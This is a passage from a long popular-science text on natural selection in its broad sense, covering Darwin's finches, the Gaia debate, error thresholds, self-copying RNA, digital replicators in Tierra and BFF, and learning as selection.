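where *P* is the trait's total variance, *G* is the part due to genes whose effects add up, and *B* is larger when selection is weaker. If *P* is 1, *G* is 0.5 and *B* is 10, the population closes 1/22 of the gap each generation, or about 93% of it in 58 generations. Now suppose that the best value itself moves by 0.05 each generation. The population can keep pace only when 1/22 of the gap equals 0.05, so it stays 1.1 behind, which is slightly more than one standard deviation, for as long as the movement continues.

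Other species can change what counts as a good fit. When another severe drought hit Daphne Major in 2004–2005, large ground finches had settled there and competed with the medium ground finches for food. This time, medium ground finches with large beaks were at a disadvantage, according to Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*. Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, conclude that evolution is predictable in the short term but not in the long term, because the environment fluctuates unpredictably.

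When two species keep adapting to each other, biologists call it *coevolution*. Lenski describes an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved resistance to a virus called T7, the virus evolved to infect the resistant cells, and the cycle repeated. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen named this kind of evolutionary race after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

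A population can even evolve to be less fit than its ancestors. Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams grew yeast in which a second type replaced the first, and a third replaced the second. Each new type was fitter than the one it replaced, yet the first could outcompete the third.

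## Persisting without reproducing

A collection of things can change because some last longer than others, even if none of them reproduces. This is *selection by survival*. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica break down while its quartz grains survive, which is why many beaches are mostly quartz sand. Lewontin's conditions require reproduction, so by his definition the quartz has not undergone natural selection. But some biologists and philosophers think survival alone can explain features of living things that do not reproduce in the ordinary way, such as giant clonal plants, whole branches of the tree of life and perhaps all life on Earth.

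### Filtering and accumulating

Suppose 500 fragile objects each have a 10% risk of destruction at every step, and 500 durable ones have a 1% risk. After 50 steps, about 500 × 0.9^50 ≈ 3 fragile objects and 500 × 0.99^50 ≈ 302 durable ones remain, so durable objects have gone from half of the collection to 99% of it. The replicator rule describes this correctly if an object that survives a step counts as leaving one copy of itself. But the lowest risk in the collection is still 1%, as it was at the start. After 500 steps, only about three objects would be left, each with that same 1% risk.

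Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calls such a process a progressive sieve. Sober's toy is also a progressive sieve, because shaking it never makes a ball smaller.

The result changes if survivors can acquire new traits. Suppose that at each step one survivor in a hundred undergoes a change that halves its risk from then on. These are the expected numbers:

| Risk per step | At the start | After 50 steps, no new traits | After 50 steps, with new traits |
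|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 3 | 2 |
| Between 1% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1% | 500 | 302 | 183 |
| Below 1% | 0 | 0 | 139 |

About 42% of the survivors are now better than anything in the original collection. An object that gains one improvement tends to last longer, which gives it more time to gain another. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle proposed in 2014 that things that never reproduce could become better at lasting through this process.

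The example assumes that objects improve, though. If changes were as likely to double the risk as to halve it, survival would still favour the lucky objects, but no object would tend to improve. Improvements also cannot spread between objects, so each object had to gain all of its own, and only about six of the 330 survivors have gained three or more. If the objects copied themselves, one object's improvement could spread through the whole collection, and the next improvement would then almost always arise in an object that already had the first.

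### Sorting by stability

In *Stability-based sorting*, Toman and Flegr (2017) regard natural selection as a special case of a more general process, in which things that last accumulate as others disappear, whether or not they have a common origin. In a snowfall, for example, the more durable flakes build up in the snow cover. This is sorting for *static stability*. Things that copy themselves are also sorted for *dynamic stability*, which depends on how much faster copies appear than disappear. A short-lived organism can have high dynamic stability if it breeds fast enough.

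Durable things last by definition, as Toman and Flegr admit. Their more interesting claim is that static sorting can produce traits that take one or two changes, but not an eye with a lens. This is because, however many fragile snowflakes have melted, the next ones to fall are no more durable than the first.

The snowflake case is a poor guide to systems in which survivors affect what forms next. *From episodes to populations* describes a model by Adler in which energy and simple components flow through a space where patterns interact. Nothing copies itself, but patterns that last longer have more influence on what forms later. The model kept producing new patterns for thousands of generations. Past success therefore has to affect new variation somehow, but it can do so without copying.

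Sorting may also preserve traits that selection within a species works against. A female that reproduces without males can leave about twice as many daughters as one that has equal numbers of sons and daughters, so we might expect asexual mutants to take over. Toman and Flegr suggest that this has often happened, but that the asexual lineages later died out because they had less genetic variety to adapt to changing conditions. The lineages left would then be those that could not easily give up sex. In mammals, for example, some genes work only when inherited from the father, which makes fatherless offspring very unlikely to develop. Testing this explanation would mean comparing extinction rates in lineages with and without such barriers. This sorting is also not purely survival without reproduction, because species split into new species.

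### Clonal plants

Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah, covers about 40 hectares and is thousands of years old. It looks like a forest, but its stems grow from one root system, which sends up new stems as old ones die. Nearly all of its success has come from growing and persisting this way, which a count of its seedlings would not measure.

Such plants led the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard to propose measuring fitness by how long a lineage lasts instead of by counting offspring. *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (Bouchard 2008) starts from the idea that fitness is how well an organism copes with its surroundings, which biologists usually have to estimate from the number of offspring. A grove like Pando can keep competitors out, survive grazing and reach a wider range of soils by spreading.

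Arthur explains how Pando could accumulate improvements. Stems last longer in some places than in others, and a new stem comes up within 30 to 40 metres of an existing one. The grove therefore becomes denser where conditions are good. If new stems could come up anywhere, a successful stem's position would have no effect on where the next one grew, and improvements would not accumulate.

This is good evidence that counting offspring can be the wrong way to measure a plant's success, but weaker evidence that selection can work without reproduction, because new stems resemble old ones in where they grow. One could also describe Pando as a population of stems that reproduce, and Arthur accepts that the same argument applies to any asexual species.

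Arthur's more general claim is that cumulative selection doesn't need a population. He adapts Dawkins's *Hamlet* example to a lock with 23 letter wheels, each of which stays put once it shows the right letter. At one try per second, a single lock would reach the combination in about ten minutes even if the wheels had to come right in a fixed order. According to Arthur, cumulative selection requires only that:

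1. the features of a thing vary randomly over time;
2. some of its states last longer than others;
3. it does not change so fast that it loses earlier gains.

A single system can improve under these conditions, but a living system's partial successes may not last as the lock's do, and a bad change can destroy the system along with everything it has gained. The conditions are also very broad. Arthur applies them even to neural networks trained by gradient descent, where only the choice of data is random, and he concedes that perhaps too many processes fit his description.

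### Clades and songs

A *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the birds. A clade cannot reproduce, because any new branch is still part of it, but some clades last longer than others. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) would therefore count persistence as fitness, and a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as inheritance.

He compares clades to clones of bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that keeps growing cells at a constant density. Suppose a mutation makes a cell's descendants vary in the temperature they prefer. At a steady temperature, many of them will grow poorly, and the clone's share of the population will shrink. If the temperature fluctuates, the clone may outlast uniform ones because of its variety, which is a property of the clone as a whole and not of any single cell.

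However, not every difference in survival between groups results from selection *of* groups. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, imagine grey squirrels driving red squirrels to extinction because each grey squirrel is better at finding food. Competition between individuals explains this whole result. It would not explain sexual species outlasting asexual ones because genetic variety helped the sexual species survive sudden changes. For Hermida and Okasha, a case counts as group selection only if selection among individuals does not account for the link between the group's trait and its survival. Doolittle's varied clones meet this condition.

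Doolittle also proposes that selection can act on recurring processes, which he sums up as "It's the song, not the singer". Microbes convert nitrogen from one chemical form to another in a cycle that has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out each step have changed. The cycle is the song and the microbes are the singers. Each step leaves a substance that some other microbe can live on, so the cycle keeps creating opportunities for organisms that can perform the next step, and if one species dies out, another can take its place.

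The slogan describes the nitrogen cycle well, but treating a cycle as a unit of selection requires a way to tell cycles apart. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, proposes counting a recycling pathway and its genes as one unit only if the pathway has its own effect on the planet's climate or chemistry and this effect influences how long the pathway lasts. For example, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, pathways suited to low oxygen gave way to ones that could work with more. Boyle's criterion makes competition between cycles easier to identify, but the winning cycle only has to create conditions that suit its own microbes, and these need not be good for life in general.

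### The Gaia hypothesis

In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that living things regulate the Earth's atmosphere and climate in ways that keep the planet habitable. Lovelock called the system Gaia. Life has lasted about four billion years while the Sun has grown steadily brighter. Organisms also recycle scarce nutrients on a huge scale.

Evolutionary biologists, including Dawkins and, at that time, Doolittle, objected that natural selection could not produce such a system. Selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, whatever their effect on the planet. There is also only one Earth, and it does not reproduce.

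The organisms in a new pond may come from hundreds of older ponds, so the new community need not resemble any one of them. This is a problem for the idea that ecological communities reproduce when their members colonise new places. Doolittle quotes Godfrey-Smith on such cases: "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all." Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, replies that researchers should find out how much resemblance is left instead of assuming there is too little. He describes simulations of microbes in connected flasks, in which communities that improved their surroundings grew denser and spread into other flasks. Enough of their make-up survived the move for selection between communities to work, and regulation was best when the flasks mixed at an intermediate rate.

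Papers by Doolittle, Lenton, Boyle, and Hermida and Okasha appeared in an August 2025 Royal Society journal issue on the evolution of biospheres. Doolittle's case for Gaia relies on persistence. Everything alive today, which makes up the living part of Gaia, is a single clade descended from one ancestral population. That population must once have had competitors, and Doolittle thinks its descendants probably outlasted them for reasons such as their ability to exchange genes and eat one another.

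Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", but Hermida and Okasha accept it as natural selection if there is a population to select from. They object that Gaia has no such population, because the rival clades must have died out very early, before most of the features that the Gaia hypothesis is meant to explain had appeared.

They illustrate the difference with an example from Sober. A class of children may all be good at music because each child had years of lessons, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. Lessons explain why each child is good at music, while the exam explains why the class contains these children and not others. Natural selection works like the exam, whereas a history of one changing planet is like the lessons. The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. With only one parent, the parent's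 fitness equals the average, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term contains all the change.

Hermida and Okasha also doubt that anyone could tell selection from luck in a single case. If a coin biased towards heads lands heads once, it is hard to say whether the bias was responsible. Similarly, life on Earth may have acquired a trait that made extinction less likely but survived for some other reason.

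Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) answer in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that a theory of Gaia must be consistent with natural selection but need not be derived from it, just as weather forecasters do not start from quantum mechanics. Meynell and Lopez argue in *Gaia* that the Earth can be an organism without being a unit of natural selection. Hermida and Okasha agree that an explanation can be useful without being Darwinian. The question is then whether anything within the system tends to make it more stable.

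### A mechanism within the system

Lovelock and Andrew Watson's Daisyworld model was an early attempt to find such a mechanism. Black daisies warm an imaginary planet and white daisies cool it, and both grow best at the same temperature. White daisies do better when the planet is too hot and black daisies do better when it is too cold, so the temperature stays nearly constant while the planet's sun brightens. But this result depends on the temperatures at which the daisies grow best. Boyle explains that if white daisies grew best in colder conditions than black ones, they would benefit from the cooling they caused, spread further and make the planet colder still.

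Lenton argues that survival alone can explain why lasting biospheres are common among the survivors, but not why a biosphere would tend to acquire traits that help it last. He proposes *sequential selection*, in which an unstable arrangement of species and environment soon collapses, and the system keeps changing until it reaches a stable one, which by definition lasts longer. If each collapse wiped out everything, the next arrangement would be no better on average. But many species usually survive and can take part in the next arrangement, so the system has a kind of memory.

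He compares the process to a gas molecule moving at random through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The molecule will probably end up in the largest box because most of the possible positions are there. Similarly, there are many more ways to put together a large, diverse biosphere than a small, simple one. In a simulation called Tangled Nature, mutations occasionally produce a species that upsets the existing community. The communities that follow tend to be larger and more diverse, and the upheavals become rarer.

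Boyle doubts that more diverse systems are generally more stable, and argues that if the mechanism doesn't require life, it should also work on lifeless planets. Boyle's third objection is that any collapse could end all life. If life had a 90% chance of surviving each collapse, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten. In the simulations, total extinction becomes less likely as the community grows, which partly answers this objection but doesn't help with the early collapses.

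Earth's history does not settle the matter. Lenton points out that background extinction rates have fallen over the past half-billion years, as his theory predicts, but he admits that outside shocks such as meteorite impacts have also changed over time. And ice covered most of the planet as recently as 635 million years ago. Boyle summarises evidence from a leading critic, the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell, who argues that evolutionary innovations have made conditions worse for life at least as often as better. Tyrrell also thinks a slightly warmer Earth would support more plant growth, which would be odd if life were keeping the temperature at the best level for life.

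A further difficulty is that we can learn little from Earth's long history of life about whether biospheres usually last. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has stayed habitable long enough for them to evolve, so they would see such a history whether these planets were common or one in a trillion. Arthur and Wilkinson think that selection by survival adds little to this point unless the surviving things also change.

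Arthur doubts that luck could be enough, even with so many planets. A trillion random guesses, one per planet, could be expected to find a particular sequence of letters only if it were about eight letters long or shorter. This argument is strong if a lasting biosphere needs many separate features to appear together by chance, but much weaker if, as Gaia's critics believe, the by-products of ordinary metabolism provide most of those features and only a few depend on luck.

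Other planets could provide a better test. Stars like the Sun brighten with age, so the zone where water can stay liquid moves outwards. If biospheres tend to stabilise their planets, Lenton expects astronomers to find life more often near the zone's hot inner edge, where life has survived as the star brightened. If most biospheres die out early, there should be no such pattern.

### Functional information

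In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law that would cover minerals and stars as well as living things. It concerns *functional information*, which measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to perform a function to a given standard:

*I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*)

Here *E* is the standard and *F*(*E*) is the fraction of all possible arrangements that meet or exceed it. If half of them do, the functional information is 1 bit, and if one in 1,024 does, it is 10 bits. In Dawkins's example, the function is matching the line from *Hamlet*. About one random string in 4.5 trillion matches at least half of the 28 characters, which gives 42 bits. One string in 27^28 matches all of them, which gives 133 bits.

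According to the proposed law, functional information increases when a system can take many arrangements and these undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues count persistence alone as a function, so the law can apply to minerals.

The law is close to true by definition. If selection for a function means keeping the arrangements that perform it better, the standard reached will rise, fewer possible arrangements will meet it, and *I* will increase. The formula also doesn't give the rate of increase or the point at which it will stop. In the example of the 1,000 objects, suppose the two original kinds are the only ones possible and equally numerous. All of them meet the 10% standard, which gives 0 bits, and half meet the 1% standard, which gives 1 bit. Sorting raises the typical survivor from 0 bits to 1, and no further increase is possible.

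The value also depends on the chosen function. As the snails on Johannesson's skerry evolved, their shells gained functional information for staying on the rock but lost it for resisting crabs. Even when the function is agreed, we can rarely calculate *F*. The calculation is easy for strings of letters, but nobody can count how many of all possible genomes would produce a bacterium that grows at a given speed.

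Arthur objects that selection does not always make things more complex. Some organisms have evolved shorter genomes, and if shorter genomes last better, selection will favour them. This counts against a law of increasing complexity, but functional information is different from complexity. A short genome can have more functional information than a long one if very few possible genomes work as well as it does.

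## How copying begins in molecules and in computer memory

An improvement in one object can spread to others only if something copies it. Every organism alive today copies itself with machinery that selection has refined, but selection among copies cannot explain the first copier. Researchers study how copying begins by reducing it to a few molecules or by looking for it in computer memory filled with random code.

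### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

The virus Qβ infects bacteria and copies its RNA genes with an enzyme called a replicase. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and a supply of nucleotides. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, where copying continued, and they repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the time between transfers to five minutes, which favoured the strands that multiplied fastest.

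In a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase. These genes were useless in the tube, and a strand that had lost them took less time to copy. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length.

The final strands multiplied 15 times as fast as the original ones. Their shorter length explains only part of this. Strands 17% as long would multiply about six times as fast if the replicase added nucleotides at the same rate, but it added them 2.6 times as fast. Mills and colleagues suggested that the shorter strands also interacted better with the replicase. The replicase cannot finish copying a random fragment of the virus, but the successful strands had kept the sequences it recognises.

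Selection thus favoured whatever copied well in that tube, even though the result was useless as a virus. But the experimenters had supplied an enzyme made by living cells, so the experiment shows how copiers evolve once copying is possible but doesn't show how copying started.

### The error threshold

Copying errors supply variation, but too many of them destroy the information that selection would otherwise keep. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose the best sequence in a population is *L* nucleotides long, and each nucleotide has a chance *u* of being wrong in a copy. A fraction (1 − *u*)^*L* of its copies will then be perfect. If the best sequence makes *σ* copies for every one that an average competitor makes, selection can maintain it only if

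*σ*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

When *u* is small, this means that *u* must be below about ln *σ*/*L*. This limit is the *error threshold*.

A sequence of 100 nucleotides might, for example, make ten copies for each one made by its competitors. With an error rate of 1%, about 37% of its copies are perfect, or 3.7 out of every ten. The sequence can then settle at about 30% of the population, with its mutants making up the rest. With an error rate of 3%, fewer than 5% of its copies are perfect, or about 0.5 out of every ten, so the sequence disappears even though it still copies ten times as fast as its competitors. The threshold in this example is about 2.3%.

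At an error rate of 1%, the same tenfold advantage could not maintain a sequence longer than about 229 nucleotides. This is a problem for theories of how life began, because a long sequence needs accurate copying, but an enzyme that copies accurately may itself need a long sequence.

### RNA that copies RNA

Some strands of RNA, called *ribozymes*, fold into shapes that speed up chemical reactions, as protein enzymes do. According to the RNA world hypothesis, early life used RNA both to store information and to copy it. Biologists know of no organism with a ribozyme that copies RNA, so researchers have evolved some in the laboratory. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* recounts that the best one in 2001 could add 14 nucleotides to a strand. By 2013, one could make strands of more than 200 nucleotides, but only from suitable templates, and it could not copy itself.

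In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) compared two copying ribozymes and found them on opposite sides of the error threshold. Each had to copy the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA. The copying ribozyme first builds a complementary strand, then uses that strand as the template for a new copy of the original. Over both steps, the older ribozyme got 81.4% of the nucleotides right and the newer one 89.1%. After each round, the researchers selected the hammerheads that could still cut.

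By the eighth round, the hammerheads copied by the older ribozyme had lost nearly all their cutting activity, and their sequences were drifting towards randomness. Those copied by the newer ribozyme still worked, and they included new variants three to eight times as fit as the original. These variants were worse at cutting but so much easier to copy that they spread anyway.

The newer ribozyme's error rate of 10.9% is above the rough limit of 1/27, or 3.7%, for copying 27 nucleotides. But selection was strong, and only ten of the 27 nucleotides tolerate no change at all. If errors are equally likely at every position, the newer ribozyme gets all ten right in about 32% of copies and the older one in about 13%. Working hammerheads would then need about a threefold advantage with the newer ribozyme and an eightfold advantage with the older one.

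The experimenters still relied on protein enzymes to multiply the surviving hammerheads between rounds, and the copying ribozyme did not copy itself. It is 182 nucleotides long, and Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that a fidelity of 97% to 98% would probably be enough for it to evolve by copying its own kind. Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex* that a ribozyme from the same family holds the strand it is copying much as protein enzymes do, which suggests that evolution produced similar solutions in RNA and protein.

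A shorter ribozyme would have fewer nucleotides to copy. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found a ribozyme only 45 nucleotides long, called QT45, after 18 rounds of selection that began with about 12 trillion random sequences. It joins building blocks of three nucleotides each in a partly frozen solution at −7 °C. QT45 made its complementary strand in one reaction, with 94.1% of the nucleotides correct, and made a new copy of itself from that complement in another. No earlier ribozyme of this type had done either.

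RNA has trouble copying itself because a strand must be folded to work as an enzyme but unfolded to serve as a template. The strand also sticks to its complement, forming an inactive pair. To make QT45 copy itself, Gianni and colleagues had to supply the right building blocks and one ready-made piece of six nucleotides, which helped keep the template free.

Each reaction yielded only about 0.2% in 72 days. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days under the study's standard conditions, so roughly a third of it would break down over those 72 days. Its accuracy is also too low. In Gianni and colleagues' model, working variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population at an accuracy of 94.1%, but about 12% at 97.4%, which another ribozyme has reached.

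The next step is to run both reactions together, repeatedly. In 2025 James Attwater and colleagues used cycles of freezing, thawing and changing acidity to let a larger ribozyme copy RNA exponentially. QT45 can copy both strands of a simple test RNA in cycles like these, but it has not yet completed a cycle of copying itself.

### Parasites in the test tube and in Tierra

Once some molecules can make copies, others can exploit them. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) used RNA that carries the gene for its own replicase, the enzyme that copies it, and supplied the machinery for making the enzyme. Parasitic strands evolved that lacked a working replicase gene and were copied by the enzyme made from other strands. Over a long experiment, the original RNA diversified into several lineages of hosts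 and parasites that coexisted.

Parasites, which use the enzyme without contributing any, may have helped early copiers to diversify. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports simulations in which one or two hosts with a parasite could last under a wider range of conditions than hosts alone.

The biologist Thomas Ray saw parasites evolve in a computer too. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that he had written to copy itself. The program found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra did not score the programs, which competed only for memory and processor time.

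One parasite arose when a single change turned the marker in front of the copying instructions into the marker for the end of the program. The program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions, and its offspring lacked the copying instructions. Programs in Tierra could not overwrite each other but could run each other's code, so these offspring could reproduce by running a neighbour's copying instructions.

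Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs became *hyper-parasites*. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the ordinary parasites extinct. Later programs could copy themselves only when similar programs were nearby, and cheats evolved that exploited them.

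Ray didn't design these relationships, but he designed much of what made them possible. Besides the first copier, he provided memory protection, random mutations, and a "reaper" that removed old or faulty programs when memory filled up. He also made the programming language unusually tolerant of mutations. The way Tierra divided processor time also affected what evolved. If every program got the same amount, short programs had an advantage, as short strands did in Spiegelman's tube.

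### Copiers from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their simple language, BFF. The computer did not measure how well any program did. It repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran them as one program that could rewrite itself, then separated the halves and returned them to the soup.

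In 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutations. When the researchers planted a working copier in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without a planted copier, only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover that early, so few of the copiers could have been there from the start. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

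Two of these researchers, working with three others, have since corrected that conclusion. The 2024 study detected copiers only once they had taken over, so it could not separate how they arose from how they spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested each program directly by running it with random partners for five generations and checking how much of it survived. They then compared the soup with methods that simply generated random programs:

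| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

Each program is 64 bytes long, so the value 64 helps by lining up the place a program copies from with the matching place in its partner.

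The last two methods relied on people knowing which bytes a copier needs. Knierim and colleagues also tested mutation with all byte values equally likely, giving each byte a 1% chance of changing at each step, about the rate in the soup. Finding a copier this way took 440 million programs. Interaction is therefore a better way to find copiers than untuned mutation, but a worse way than tuned mutation. Copiers still need interaction to spread, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put a copy.

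How easily copiers arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version, and no copiers arose in billions of runs of the code. The chance of randomly generating a particular 25-byte string is about 1 in 10^60.

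The main BFF runs started without a hand-written copier, but the language included two instructions that copy a byte from one place to another. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions, is fixed. A BFF program therefore has to copy only its own 64 bytes, while a living cell must also reproduce the machinery that reads its genes.

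### Copying and problem-solving together

Copiers in the BFF soup have no task besides copying. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a scored task, which was to calculate a formula. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for a simulated Z80, a real processor, and divided them among 32 niches, each with its own formula, such as *n*² + *n*. A program that gave the right answers for three test numbers had up to a 100% chance of running joined to a partner, compared with 30% for one that failed. Passing the test did not copy a program, so a lineage could spread only if it had also evolved a way to copy itself.

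The first successful copiers used a chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. The chain filled all 32 bytes and left no room for a calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread. Later copiers used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed as few as four bytes for copying and could use the rest to calculate, so the number of solved tasks rose again. LDIR copiers also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. They still had an advantage there because mutations were less likely to break them.

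The short copier depended heavily on the designers' choices. LDIR needs a starting address, a destination and the number of bytes to copy. The simulated processor's starting values already supplied the first and last, so the program had only to set the destination. When the researchers disabled LDIR and similar instructions, except one that copies a single byte, programs evolved a longer loop around that instruction. This loop consistently took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without them it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

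In most runs of the main experiment, taking many steps to pass the test also reduced a program's chance to interact. Many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. A few stopped early only during the test and kept running when they had a partner to copy into. They could usually tell the two situations apart because the processor held the test number in a place that was always set to zero outside the test, and the test number itself was zero only one time in 16.

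Programs solved the harder formulas only when they were occasionally paired with programs from other niches. When 5% of pairings drew on the whole population, code that solved a simple formula could reach a niche with a harder one and serve as a starting point there. Programs in completely separate niches solved only the simplest type of formula, in which the input is never squared or cubed. When half of all pairings drew on the whole population, programs again did worse on the harder formulas.

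Cicala and colleagues also replaced evolved copying with a built-in command that copied programs exactly. Evolved copying had produced more varied routes to each solution, but programs with the built-in command solved more of the hard tasks because they could use all 32 bytes for the calculation and always passed it on intact.

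## Learning within a lifetime as selection

An animal can improve within its own lifetime by repeating what worked and dropping what did not, whereas the programs in a digital soup improve only as some replace others. Psychologists have long compared such learning in animals to natural selection, and the two share some mathematics. Whether they are the same process depends on what varies in a learner and what preserves its successes.

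### From puzzle boxes to selection by consequences

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and put food outside. In one box, a cat could open the door by pulling a loop of wire. At first it scratched, bit and pushed at everything until it happened to pull the loop. Over many trials the cat gradually stopped making the useless movements and escaped sooner. Thorndike concluded that when a response leads to satisfaction, an animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation, and when a response leads to discomfort, the animal becomes less likely to repeat it. He called this the *law of effect*.

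The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied the same kind of learning under the name *operant conditioning*, and in 1981 he argued that it is a form of selection. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984, a reprint) lists it between natural selection and the evolution of cultures. He argued that inherited behaviour works well only in conditions like those that selected it, so an animal that can strengthen new responses can cope with conditions its ancestors never met. He thought selection by consequences occurs only in living things and the machines they make, which would exclude the quartz grains on a beach.

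Birdsong provides some of the best evidence for comparing learning to selection. An adult Bengalese finch sings the same note at a slightly different pitch each time. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard picked a note and played a burst of noise whenever a bird sang it below a certain pitch. The birds soon shifted the note upwards. They could learn to do this because their pitch varied, so some versions of the note set off the noise and others didn't.

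Some learning is harder to explain as selection. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. After food appeared on the eleventh day, these rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout before food had rewarded any of their turns.

### Antibodies as the clearest case

Burnet's theory of antibodies describes selection inside a body, and later work revealed a closer resemblance to evolution. When a foreign substance activates an antibody-making cell, the cell divides and its antibody genes mutate at up to a million times the usual rate. Most of these mutations make no difference or make the antibody bind its target less tightly. The daughter cells compete to capture the substance, and those that bind it best are most likely to survive and divide again. After several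 rounds, the antibodies bind much more tightly, and some of the successful cells survive for years as a memory of the infection.

This process meets Lewontin's conditions, with cells in place of organisms. The mutations are concentrated in a few genes, as in Barnett's bacteria, but they are still blind because the cell has no information about which ones will improve its binding.

*A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001) tries to define selection broadly enough to cover genes, antibodies and operant learning without making the definition empty. It requires variation, copying and interaction with an environment, and copying and interaction must alternate so that the interaction affects which variants are copied. Antibody-making cells fit easily, but learned behaviour is harder to fit because a lever press is over in a second and the next press does not descend from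 it as a daughter cell descends from its parent.

One answer is to treat behaviour as a population of responses. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* argues that selection can explain learning only if learning changes the make-up of such a population. On this account, responses must recur but need not copy themselves. If 2 of a rat's first 100 movements are lever presses and 60 of a later 100 are, the population has changed. But the learning persisted through a change in the rat's nervous system, not through the presses themselves, and counting presses does not show whether anything in the nervous system competes or is copied.

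In *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, a reply to Hull and his colleagues, Heschl (2001) reserves the word "selection" for living organisms that spread or disappear through reproduction, and describes both antibody mutation and operant learning as largely non-random rearrangements inside an organism. This is too strict for antibodies, since the cells that make them are alive, reproduce and die, but it is a fairer objection to operant learning. Similarly, Bickhard and Campbell report that nearly all immunologists accept selection as the explanation of antibodies, fewer researchers accept it for learning, and there is no consensus on creative thought.

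### Bayes's rule and the replicator rule

*Bayes's rule* is a formula for how much to believe each of several hypotheses after seeing new evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times its relative likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis made the evidence divided by the average of that probability over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a bag comes from one of three factories, whose bags contain 20%, 40% and 60% red balls. Someone who knows how many bags each factory makes starts with the probabilities in the table, then draws a red ball. The average likelihood of drawing red is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.4.

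| Red balls in the bag | Old probability | Relative likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

These are the same numbers as for the birds with 8, 10 and 12 mm beaks, because Bayes's rule has the same form as the replicator rule, with probability in place of population share and relative likelihood in place of relative fitness. After ten red balls in a row, each put back before the next draw, the third hypothesis would have a probability of about 97%, which was also the share of birds with 12 mm beaks after ten generations. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, just as selection alone could not produce a 13 mm beak.

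Darwin's cousin Francis Galton built a device in 1877 that illustrates both rules. Beads in its top compartment represent the parents' traits. As they fall, a curved divider removes some of them according to fitness, and the rest settle at the bottom as the next generation. Statisticians now use the device to teach Bayes's rule, according to *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016).

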